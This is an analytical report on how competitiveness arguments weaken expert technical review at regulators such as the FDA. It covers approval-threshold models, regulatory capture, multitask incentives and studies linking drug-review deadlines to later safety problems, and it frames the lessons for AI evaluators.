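# How competitiveness arguments loosen technical review inside regulators, and what this means for AI evaluators

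## How technical review works and where competitiveness arguments enter it

In many industries, a company may not sell or operate a new product until a regulator allows it. The United States has such rules for drugs, new chemicals, radio services, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and other countries have similar ones. In a technical review, the regulator's expert staff examine whether the product meets a legal standard of safety, effectiveness or non-interference (a new radio service, for instance, must not disrupt other people's signals). Review takes time and money. Companies, politicians and sometimes the regulators' own chiefs make the competitiveness argument, which is that review should go faster or demand less because the nation or its industry will otherwise fall behind rivals.

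The competitiveness argument is now made about artificial intelligence too. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice-President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill" a transformative industry (Kalpadakis, 2025, *Beyond the deregulation dilemma*). Government and private bodies now test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and report what they find. These AI evaluators are new, but regulators of drugs and aircraft have faced the same argument for decades, and their experience is the best guide to how it affects expert judgement.

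### From application to decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before it goes on sale, is a clear example of technical review. The FDA's patient guide, *Step 4*, describes the process. A company files everything it has on the drug, from animal studies to large trials in patients. The review team checks that the file is complete and can refuse it if it isn't. A medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. A project manager assembles the individual reviews into an "action package", the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. The process takes six to ten months for a complete application.

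Under the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, the project manager on the review team is both the company's main contact and the person responsible for making sure the review finishes on schedule.

### The standard, the bar and the clock

The legal standard is what the law requires a company to show. For a drug's effectiveness, US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The evidence bar is the amount and quality of proof a reviewer must see before accepting that the company has met the standard. The time allowed for review is separate from both, and usually comes from a deadline the agency has agreed to.

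A regulator can change how much evidence it requires without a change in the law. The FDA had long expected two convincing trials, although since 1997 it has had the power to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or from similar drugs. In February 2026, the head of its biologics centre and its commissioner announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would become the normal requirement. Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft does not change the statute but may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

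Prasad and Makary themselves give the statistical case for two trials. If a drug does nothing, one trial will favour it by chance about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both favour it about 6 times. How much this matters depends on the share of tested drugs that don't work. Suppose companies bring 1,000 candidates to this stage and 100 of them work. If a trial detects nine in ten working drugs, 90 of those will pass, along with about 22 of the 900 that do nothing, so one in five approved drugs will be ineffective. A second trial would bring that share below 1 per cent. If 500 of the 1,000 work, a single trial keeps it under 3 per cent.

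Prasad and Makary argue from the more hopeful assumption. They write that modern drug makers understand the biology of what they test and that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. They reject the charge that the FDA is relaxing its standards. The draft guidance partly supports them, because the single trial must be especially persuasive and the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that looked unlikely to work beforehand. But the draft also allows a weaker statistical result than usual in some circumstances. The default number of trials has still dropped, and whether better evidence from each trial makes up for that will depend on how firmly reviewers hold companies to the rest of the guidance.

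An early target date can also lapse if reviewers find an unexpected problem. An internal procedure of the FDA (2015) defines an "expedited review" as one in which the team intends to act at least a month before its deadline, provided that no such problem turns up and the team keeps its staff.

### Three forms of loosening

Loosening technical review can mean giving reviewers less time, accepting a lower standard of evidence, or moving the decision away from expert staff. Each can happen without the others.

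Review time is the easiest part to separate, because a government can shorten it by paying for more reviewers, without reducing the hours of scrutiny or the proof they require. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000, and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The study measured speed, not the quality of the decisions, so it doesn't show whether the faster reviews were as good.

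The one-trial default, by contrast, saves the company money and leaves reviewers as many months as before. Prasad and Makary estimate that a single pivotal trial costs a company between $30 million and $150 million.

Moving the decision is harder to spot because a senior official normally signs anyway. The decision moves when that official overrules the review team for reasons outside the evidence, or when someone else does the examining. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a roadmap from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, proposes a milder version. In a pilot, hospitals, contract research firms and regulatory advisers would help companies prepare their applications to start first trials in humans, and would also review them. The FDA would still look at the submissions as they come in, but institutions that had helped write the application would do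 part of the examination.

### The argument and its neighbours

*Operation TrialBlazer* also makes the government's competitiveness argument, that the United States faces "competitors that are moving faster, scaling quickly, and winning the race" for investment. China's share of early-stage trials passed the American share in 2021, and in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials, 39 per cent of the world total.

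These figures describe where companies run trials, but they do not show that American reviewers are slow. According to the roadmap, the FDA's 30-day wait before a trial may start is comparable to the wait in China and Australia, while ethics-board approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months. HHS does find delay before the application, where companies wait up to 60 days for a meeting and run unnecessary studies because the FDA has explained its requirements poorly. Clearer instructions would fix much of that. A study of cancer drug approvals from 2020 to 2025, covered by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS in *China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals*, found that China approved more drugs but the FDA tended to approve them faster and earlier.

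Three other kinds of pressure look much like competitiveness arguments to an outsider. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask how much of the complaint would remain if there were no foreign rival.

Ordinary lobbying survives the test, because a company that finds a rule expensive will object whether or not another country has a cheaper one. In practice, lobbyists often use the national version of the competitiveness argument. Wu (2026) reported in *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'* that BIO, the main US biotechnology lobby group, published a seven-part plan in November 2026 to speed up drug development and counter China's rise. In Europe, according to Kalpadakis, the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis urged the European Commission to deregulate heavily to create a more "pro-competitive" environment.

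A backlog of applications can keep patients waiting even when there is no rival, and the American user fee began as a response to one. Applicants pay a user fee to fund the agency that reviews them, often in return for review deadlines. The think tank American Action Forum, in its *Primer*, traces the drug fee to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress passed in 1992 amid long backlogs. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* puts the fee for an application with clinical data at $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, and user fees of all kinds at about half of the FDA's budget. According to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's authority to collect the drug fee expires in September 2027, so Congress must renew it, and each renewal is a chance to add new aims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that draft agreements between the FDA and industry in August 2026 included financial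 incentives for domestic manufacturing, so a program created to clear backlogs had also taken on an industrial purpose.

A national security claim, like a competitiveness argument, depends on a rival, but the feared loss is of military strength or a secure supply of medicines rather than markets and investment. *Operation TrialBlazer* combines the two arguments, citing a national commission's warning that the country could cede military, geopolitical and economic advantages to China. It also cites earlier access to treatment for American patients as a benefit.

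Competitiveness arguments mix with other arguments because one measure can serve several purposes and its supporters have no reason to pick only one. Prasad and Makary argued for the single-trial default on grounds of cost, speed and innovation, without mentioning foreign competitors. Four months later, HHS presented the draft guidance as part of an effort to "Restore American Leadership in Clinical Trials". Kalpadakis sees a similar mix in American deregulation as a whole, which he divides into wishes to free private enterprise, to weaken the state's oversight, and to protect American industry from foreign competition. When a regulator lowers a standard after a campaign like that, nobody can attribute the whole effect to the competitiveness argument.

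Some people also dispute the premise that rules caused Europe's economic trouble. Kalpadakis reports that a coalition of 270 European civil society groups blamed corporate inertia and weak investment instead.

Competitiveness arguments can loosen review without capture, the steady bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the industry it regulates. An official who speeds up reviews out of sincere worry about China, for example, has not thereby been captured, and may even be right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that anyone alleging capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. They also separate weak capture, where industry influence reduces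 the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than without regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime.

It is hard to know what to measure. In ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that society has never agreed on the warning signs of capture, and suggests using the statute as one standard for the public interest. That works fairly well for approval decisions, since the law usually states what a company has to prove.

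### What protects the reviewers

Technical independence is the reviewers' ability to reach, record and publish a finding without pressure over what it should be. A safeguard is any rule or institution meant to protect it. The main ones are these:

- A single safety mandate confines the regulator to safety, so that an appeal to industrial growth has no legal footing.
- Sign-off by expert staff means that no approval takes effect without the agreement of the people who examined the evidence.
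- With a procedure for recorded dissent, a reviewer who disagrees can put the reasons in the file and managers have to consider them.
- Advisory committees bring in outside experts to give independent advice on difficult applications.
- Inspectors general are official watchdogs who can investigate an agency from outside its normal chain of command.
- Courts can overturn a decision that departs from the statute or lacks support in the evidence.
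- A second agency with a say can object when the first has overlooked a danger within the second agency's field.
- Publication lets outsiders compare what the staff found with what the agency decided.
- An approval that expires unless confirmed forces the company to come back with further evidence or leave the market.

Real agencies have these in partial and sometimes weak forms. The FDA has no single mandate. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, treats the balance between safe, effective drugs and quick access to them as the agency's central trade-off. HHS now goes further in *Operation TrialBlazer*, making the FDA's mission depend partly on "the continued vitality of the U.S. biomedical ecosystem it regulates". A reviewer with that mission cannot easily dismiss a competitiveness argument as irrelevant. The FDA also decides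 whether to call an advisory committee.

Dissent procedures vary similarly. Under the Equal Voice process at the FDA's drug centre, staff can express and document professional opinions, but the goal is "alignment", which the centre defines as supporting a decision without necessarily agreeing with it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), employees who helped to write or review a document can file a formal non-concurrence, and a separate programme handles differing professional opinions on established positions. Under NRC rules, employees keep their right to go to the inspector general or Congress whether or not they use that programme. These procedures create a record of dissent but don't give the dissenter a veto. The FDA also requires staff to file every review of a drug application in an official archive. Investigators and judges can use such records years later if they can obtain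 them.

### Four questions and an uneven record

We can compare cases as different as a drug and an aircraft by asking four questions about each. Who made the competitiveness argument, and in what words? What did the regulator loosen? Which safeguard stood in the way? What happened afterward?

HHS argued for the single-trial default in terms of restoring leadership, and the FDA lowered its default evidence requirement. The main check so far has been public comment on the draft guidance, which was open until 22 September 2026. That check came late, after former senior FDA officials had already objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. It is too early to know whether post-approval safety problems will follow, because withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts can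 take years to appear after a product goes on sale.

No known dataset collects cases in which competitiveness arguments loosened technical review, and a broader study of regulatory failures suggests why. *Regulatory failure* (Van der Heijden, 2022) gathered 38 articles on about 40 failures, from every part of the world except Africa, and found them too different from one another for a formal synthesis. Researchers did not even agree on what counts as a failure. Twelve of the articles cited capture, fewer than cited poor enforcement or flawed design. Half reported four or more contributing factors, so a single cause such as competitiveness will seldom explain a case.

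The cases that researchers can study are also a skewed sample. Most come from the United States, where courts, inspectors general and congressional committees make many internal documents public; the agencies that Carpenter and Moss's contributors examine are mostly American too. Van der Heijden observes that research on public governance in general leans towards successes, but research on competitiveness arguments probably leans towards failures, because crashes, lawsuits and leaked complaints prompt people to examine internal records. Carpenter and Moss note that scholars know far more about how capture makes regulation fail than about the conditions under which regulation succeeds. A faster review that hurt nobody, or a manager who heard the argument and ignored it, leaves little evidence, so the known cases can show how loosening happens but not how often.

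## Theory: how a competitiveness goal changes the decision to approve

Reviewers can never be certain that a product is good, so they use the evidence to estimate the probability that it is. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the product can go on sale. A short calculation gives this cut-off and shows how a competitiveness argument can change it.

### The approval threshold

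Let p be the probability, once the reviewers have finished, that the product is good. Approving a good product brings a benefit B, approving a bad one does harm H, and refusing a product brings neither. On average, then, approval is worth pB − (1 − p)H, which is more than zero when

p > H / (B + H).

As an illustration, if B = 1 and H = 9, a bad product does nine times as much harm as a good one does good. The threshold is then 9/10, so the regulator should approve only when the reviewers are more than 90 per cent sure the product is good.

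Suppose a minister persuades the regulator that every approval also brings the nation a gain G, because companies invest and hire at home instead of abroad. Approval is then worth G more than before, and the threshold falls to (H − G) / (B + H), which is 0.7 when G = 2. This assumes that bad products bring the gain too, as can happen when a company builds a factory for a drug that is later found not to work. If only good products bring the gain, G adds to B, and the threshold is H / (B + G + H), or 0.75.

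Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 triples the risk that a product that just passes is bad, from one in ten to three in ten. A product at 0.70 is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 on average to its users, so their loss equals the nation's gain and the two cancel in the formula. Under the formula, if G were larger than H, the regulator should approve every product without reviewing it.

The evidence a company needs also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are good, as it does with the FDA's one-trial default. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to argue that nobody can set an evidence threshold from values alone. If half of all candidates are good, the results must be nine times as likely to come from a good product as from a bad one to bring p to 0.90, but only 2.3 times as likely to bring it to 0.70. If one candidate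 in ten is good, the figures are 81 and 21. In both cases, a national gain of 2 cuts the required strength of evidence by about three-quarters.

Only p is a technical finding. B, H and G are judgements about what matters and how much, and a legislature can reasonably make them. A problem arises when the law leaves G out, as a pure safety mandate does, and an official wants it to count anyway. A product with a p of 0.80 fails a legal test of 0.90. If the official can't change the test, they can get the product approved only by having the reviewers write down a higher p.

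### Two countries

Politicians usually describe the national gain as a lead over a rival, and a lead is something only one side can have. Suppose two countries each have a product with an 80 per cent chance of being good. Approval is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 to a country's own users. A country that approves alone gains a lead worth 2, and its rival loses 2 by falling behind. If both approve, the leads cancel. The home country's results are:

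| | Rival refuses | Rival approves |
|---|---|---|
| Home refuses | 0 | −2 |
| Home approves | +1 | −1 |

The home country does better by approving, whatever the rival does, and so does the rival. Both therefore approve and end up at −1, when they would have had 0 if both had refused. The same happens for any product between 0.70 and 0.90. Each regulator has lowered its bar to gain an advantage, but neither gets one, and neither can raise its bar alone without falling behind.

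The race depends on looser approval being an advantage, and sometimes it is a handicap. *Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how manufacturers that want to sell in a large, strict market build to its rules, and then have less reason to resist similar rules at home. If foreign buyers trust a strict regulator's approval and discount a lax one's, the country that keeps its standards high gains. The race also stops if a country's gain doesn't depend on being ahead of others, as when two countries each get a factory from approving a product and both keep their factories.

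Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, analyzed a related case involving pollution rules. Where a few large firms compete for world markets, a government may gain by setting a standard so weak that tightening it would cost less than the damage it prevented. This result holds when the firms compete on output, because a lax rule leads the home firm to produce more and its rivals to cut back. A strict rule can be better if they compete on price, since the home firm raises its price, its rivals follow, and all of them earn more.

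Barrett also found that weak standards help exporters less efficiently than subsidies for exports or research do. This weakens the case for loosening review where a government could subsidize the lead it wants instead. But trade agreements restrict some of those subsidies, and where they do, lax regulation may be the cheapest substitute.

### Waiting, and the value of a reputation

In the simple calculation, the regulator decides once. In practice it can also wait and ask for more data, and *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models approval around that choice. Trial results arrive over time, and the harm they show reflects the product's true danger plus random noise. As results accumulate, the regulator's estimate of the danger becomes more precise. The regulator approves when the estimate falls to a barrier, which is low at first and rises towards a ceiling as the uncertainty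 shrinks. Early on, a sensible regulator keeps waiting even when a product looks safe enough, because the next results may change the estimate.

Waiting is valuable because approval is hard to undo. A regulator can recall a product, but Carpenter assumes that a recall doesn't restore the regulator's reputation, since observers conclude that it decided badly. He weighs the value of waiting against the benefit of approving, which grows with the number of patients who lack a treatment and the number of people willing to press their case. His example is AIDS. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, which it approved quickly. When patients objected to the price of another drug, AZT, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange instead.

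Carpenter proves that a larger payoff always shortens the expected review. His model has no foreign rival, but a national gain would enter it where patients' demands do. The regulator would then approve sooner and would accept a more dangerous product, even with perfect information. The shorter review would also mean deciding on less evidence, unless the agency found a way to learn faster.

Concern for reputation can counter the pressure to approve. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, helped it win much wider powers from Congress in 1962. According to Carpenter, a good reputation brings an agency public support, freedom from political interference, protection against attack and good recruits. An agency head who expects to lose these benefits after one bad approval has a selfish reason to resist a minister, and that motive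 may be effective even where formal safeguards are weak.

The same motive can make a regulator too cautious. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, complains that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". If that is right, reviewers act on an H that includes their own embarrassment, and outside pressure might move the threshold back to the right level, but only if the pressure is the right size. If fear of blame has inflated H to 9 in the illustrative case, a gain of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.70. That is correct if the true harm is about 2.3, but too low if the true harm is 4, because the threshold should then be 0.80.

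Concern for reputation may instead lead officials to choose whatever keeps interest groups from complaining in public, according to the economist Clare Leaver's theory of "minimal squawk". Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes her test of the theory on American utility commissions. Where states shortened commissioners' terms, the share of utilities facing a formal rate review fell from about 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990, compared with a fall from 57 to 25 per cent where terms stayed long. The estimated effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and reviews may have dropped because new commissioners needed time to learn the job. If Leaver is right, though, a well-publicised warning about losing to China could sway a regulator even if no company has bought its officials' support.

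### Capture, and who gains from missing evidence

Capture theory, classically stated in a 1971 essay by the economist George Stigler, gives a less flattering account of the same decision. In Carpenter's summary, large firms gain more from political action than small firms do, and it costs them less, so they can bend either the law or its administration in their favour. Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by looking at who wins and who loses.

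One problem with that advice is that nobody can tell from the approval threshold alone whether a regulator is captured. In the threshold formula, a captured regulator adds a company's profit in the same place that a patriotic one adds the national gain. If each is worth 2, both regulators approve at 0.70.

Carpenter's model also predicts that even a neutral regulator will approve products from large, established firms sooner, because it has seen many of their applications and is less uncertain about them. Up to a point, this holds even if a firm's safety record is worse than average. The first drug for a disease is also approved faster than later ones, because patients without any treatment press hardest for approval. National champions tend to be large and long established, so quick approvals for them would not prove either capture or the influence of a competitiveness argument.

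How a regulator treats inconclusive evidence matters more. *Corruption, regulation, and investment incentives* (De Chiara and Manna, 2022) compares two regimes. Under lenient authorization, a firm may sell its product unless there is conclusive evidence that it is harmful. Strict authorization requires conclusive evidence that the product is safe. If half of 100 new products are safe, and officials find conclusive evidence for half of the safe products and half of the harmful ones, the lenient regime approves 75 products, 25 of them harmful. The strict regime approves 25, all safe, and keeps another 25 safe products off the market.

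In this model, higher profits make leniency more attractive because each safe product that the strict regime blocks is a bigger loss. De Chiara and Manna suggest this may explain why oil-rich Texas allows hydraulic fracturing while Vermont bans it. The effect of profits can disappear when the expected harm is high. Better evidence-gathering also favours leniency if officials are honest, because fewer harmful products get through unexamined.

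Corrupt officials change the comparison. Under lenient authorization, an official can take a bribe to bury evidence of harm, and all 100 products reach the market. Under strict authorization, no one gains by burying that evidence. The official can only extort the firm by threatening to hide evidence of safety unless it pays, which lets no harmful product through. The extortion may even help society, because firms that expect to share their profits with officials invest less in risky products. De Chiara and Manna conclude that the more widespread corruption is, the stronger the case for strict authorization.

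The paper's definition of a bribe includes a promised job, so the result covers much more than cash payments. However, it depends on the assumption that officials can hide conclusive evidence but can't invent it. A manager who can pressure reviewers into calling weak evidence conclusive can get around the strict regime too. The FDA's one-trial default doesn't go as far as lenient authorization, but if the agency must now justify asking for a second trial, some of the burden of missing evidence has moved from the company to the reviewer.

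### Two goals and one that is easy to count

So far we have assumed that the regulator either weighs everything correctly or cheats. A regulator that does neither can still gradually come to favor one of its two goals if outsiders can see its progress only on that one.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks. Its best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who therefore has reason to spend time on what the test covers and neglect skills it doesn't measure, such as creativity. In a later lecture reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström said that "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder". When part of a job is hard to measure, a fixed salary can produce more balanced work than a bonus.

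The law professor Eric Biber applied the idea to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. Both conditions have to hold, because if the two goals align, work on the hard-to-measure goal doesn't set back the measured one. His examples include the FDA, which trades off safety against speed, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must promote aviation and keep it safe.

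In Biber's account, Congress can't directly observe how carefully an agency works, so it rewards and punishes what it can see, through hearings, budget changes and changes to the agency's jurisdiction. Even if industry hasn't captured the agency, staff who care about safety as much as Congress does may still put their effort into work that Congress can see. A competitiveness goal fits this pattern because it's easy to count the days a review took or the products a rival regulator approved first, but not the harms that careful review prevented. Britain has written a competitiveness duty into law for some regulators, and review deadlines similarly make speed a target.

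Neglect of this kind lowers the threshold further than the national gain alone would. If only a third of the harm from bad products becomes visible while the current leadership is in office, H counts as 3 instead of 9, and the threshold without any national gain is 3/4. A gain of 2 from every approval lowers it to 1/4, so a regulator that should require 90 per cent confidence that a product is good would approve some products that are probably bad.

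Officials also work to improve their prospects for their next job, and *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) found that having several missions weakens this incentive too. The effect is stronger when outsiders can't tell which mission an agency is pursuing, because good work then does less for an official's reputation. The paper also points to professional and specialised staff as a partial remedy, because professionals develop a shared sense of mission and specialised officials have stronger incentives.

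*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a 2018 study of US federal agencies, offers some evidence that the problem is real. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to support and restrain the same people at once. The obvious remedies are to rank the goals or separate them inside the agency, but ranking can leave the lower goal neglected and separation can cause coordination failures. Biber considers giving a second agency, with its own mission, the right to comment on the first agency's decisions or the power to block them. The power to block protects the neglected goal better, but it causes more delay and more lawsuits.

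### When a lower bar is right

The existing approval standard may itself be wrong. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the best false-positive rate, meaning the chance that a trial favours a drug that does nothing, for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. The paper found that the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual limit, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than current practice.

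The method weighs the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. In the earlier working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated the first harm from national data on the harm done by medical treatment, which gave 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. For the second, they used the severity of the disease, based on deaths and years lived with disability, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the patients who receive a useless drug during the trial and those who wait for a good one, then searched for the trial size and approval cut-off with the lowest total harm.

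| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These values also fit the threshold formula, with 0.07 as the harm and the severity as the benefit. A regulator should then approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if its chance of working is above about 9 per cent, and a drug for prostate cancer if its chance is above about 58 per cent. The threshold is lower for pancreatic cancer because patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails.

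The exact rates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all candidate drugs work. If the figure for pancreatic cancer is 60 per cent instead, the best false-positive rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. The model also uses a single figure for side effects across all diseases and assumes that a drug either works to a fixed degree or not at all. The broad finding, that one limit can't suit both a fatal disease and a mild one, doesn't depend on these assumptions.

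Three researchers at UCLA reached similar conclusions with a model that adjusts the acceptable risk of failure to patients' needs, although UCLA Anderson Review, which described their work, also called the FDA's discretion a "potentially unfair power". The FDA has moved cautiously. It has issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses some disappointment that the first approach in the guidance still calibrates a trial to the conventional false-positive rate.

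The case for a lower bar here depends only on the benefits and harms to patients, so it would be just as strong if no other country made drugs. The same reasoning supports a higher bar for milder diseases. Counting a national gain from every approval would instead lower the bar for every drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo also propose that patients, doctors and companies could advise on how bad each kind of mistake is, but only FDA officials would decide whether to approve the drug.

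### The size of H and G

Any approval bar is right for some values of H and G, so we can't use the models to judge whether a particular loosening was justified without knowing both. We can use them to work out what a government must believe about H and G if it thinks its bar is right. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this kind of calculation for a conventional trial, with a 2.5 per cent false-positive rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug. They found that it would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 they studied.

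The threshold formula can also be used to calculate the national gain that a given threshold implies. With B = 1 and H = 9, each 0.10 cut in the threshold implies an additional national gain of 1 per approval, which is as much as a good product is worth to all its users. A government that lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 must believe that the country gains 2 from each approval, even when the product turns out to be bad. China's share of the world's clinical trials, which HHS cites, can't be used to check this belief because it measures the size of the rival, not the value of one more American approval. That value could also vanish if the rival loosens its own review in response. Whatever its size, the gain may go to shareholders while the harm falls on patients, and the formula doesn't reflect this difference because it adds the two together.

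H is uncertain for other reasons. Rare injuries may appear only after many people have used a product, and one disaster can damage trust in other products that are sound. The estimate of H greatly affects how much a competitiveness argument should count. A national gain of G lowers the approval threshold by G / (B + H), so a gain of 2 takes it from 0.90 to 0.70 when the harm is 9, but only from 0.999 to 0.997 when the harm is 999. Two officials who agree about the rival and the test results can still disagree about approval if one thinks the worst case is a useless pill and the other thinks it is a catastrophe.

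## Statistical studies: drug review deadlines and later safety problems

The theory of multiple goals predicts that an agency will favour whichever goal outsiders can measure. Researchers can test this at the FDA because a 1992 law set deadlines for its drug reviews, and because withdrawals of dangerous drugs and warnings about them are public. Several research teams have used these records to study whether the FDA made worse decisions under deadline pressure, and they disagree about the answer.

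### The bargain of 1992

In the 1950s, the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months (Harvard News Office, 2008). Reviews grew longer as the agency added steps after disasters such as thalidomide. By the 1970s, critics complained more about how long the agency took to approve drugs than about which drugs it refused. The agency had no effective time limit on its reviews until 1992 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

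Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies would pay fees, the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers, and companies and patients would get quicker decisions. The FDA had 12 months to review a standard drug, cut to 10 months after 1997. It had six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory treatment or improves markedly on existing drugs. The deadline is for a decision, so the FDA can meet it by either approving or rejecting the drug.

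The FDA has to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on new drug reviews. Once a review is late, the drug can no longer count towards the target, so managers have less reason to hurry it.

Some critics in those years spoke of a "drug lag" behind Europe, which is a competitiveness argument or close to one. But the bargain rested on other grounds. Carpenter and colleagues say Congress meant to help drug companies and sick patients, especially organised ones, and the complaint they describe was about the FDA's slowness rather than its speed relative to a rival. The pressure behind the 1992 law came mainly from a backlog. The law is relevant here because it shows how a time limit affects expert review, whatever the reason for the limit.

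### Approvals before the deadline

To test whether the deadline affected when the FDA approved drugs, Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. Their model accounted for the year of submission, the size of the FDA's drug centre and the identity of the 50 largest companies.

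For standard drugs, the chance in a given month, relative to the model's baseline, was as follows:

| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

Before 1992, approvals did not cluster in month 10 or month 12 of review. Under the 12-month deadline they clustered in month 12, and when the deadline moved to month 10, so did the peak. The peak was sharper for priority drugs. Under their six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. Smaller peaks appear in months 9, 13 and 15, which fits a rule that lets the FDA take three more months when a company submits major new data late.

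Some of these estimates are imprecise. For instance, the drop from month 10 to month 11 under the 10-month deadline could be chance. But it is hard to think of anything other than the deadline that would move the peak from month 12 to month 10. Extra staff, for example, would speed up reviews generally without bunching them in one month.

### The first safety figures and the quarrel over them

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving the first estimate of how review deadlines affect drug safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. Of the drugs approved just before the deadline, 14 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the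 drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious warning a drug label can carry.

The FDA objected at once. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines", and a spokesman said the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers earlier that year to miss a deadline if necessary, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency's economists then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, and he released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected rates of later safety problems as 15 per cent for 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 per cent for 226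 others, which reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold.

The FDA published its own count, which also covered 88 deadline approvals and 226 others, and listed every drug that had a safety problem by the end of 2007. Four drugs had both problems, so the last row below counts each listed drug once.

| | Deadline approvals (88) | Other approvals (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
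| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) |

The FDA and Carpenter agree on about 15 per cent for the deadline drugs but differ over the others. Carpenter's 5 per cent would be about 11 of the others, while the FDA lists 23.

Which warnings to count is a matter of judgement. Seven of the 19 boxed warnings in the FDA's comparison group went to antidepressants and antipsychotics, such as Celexa and Seroquel, when the agency put the same warning on a whole class of drugs. Such a warning is little evidence of how carefully the agency reviewed Celexa. But the deadline group has similar cases. Two diabetes drugs, Avandia and Actos, received their warnings on the same day, and the antibiotic Trovan appears twice because the tablet and the injection had different active ingredients.

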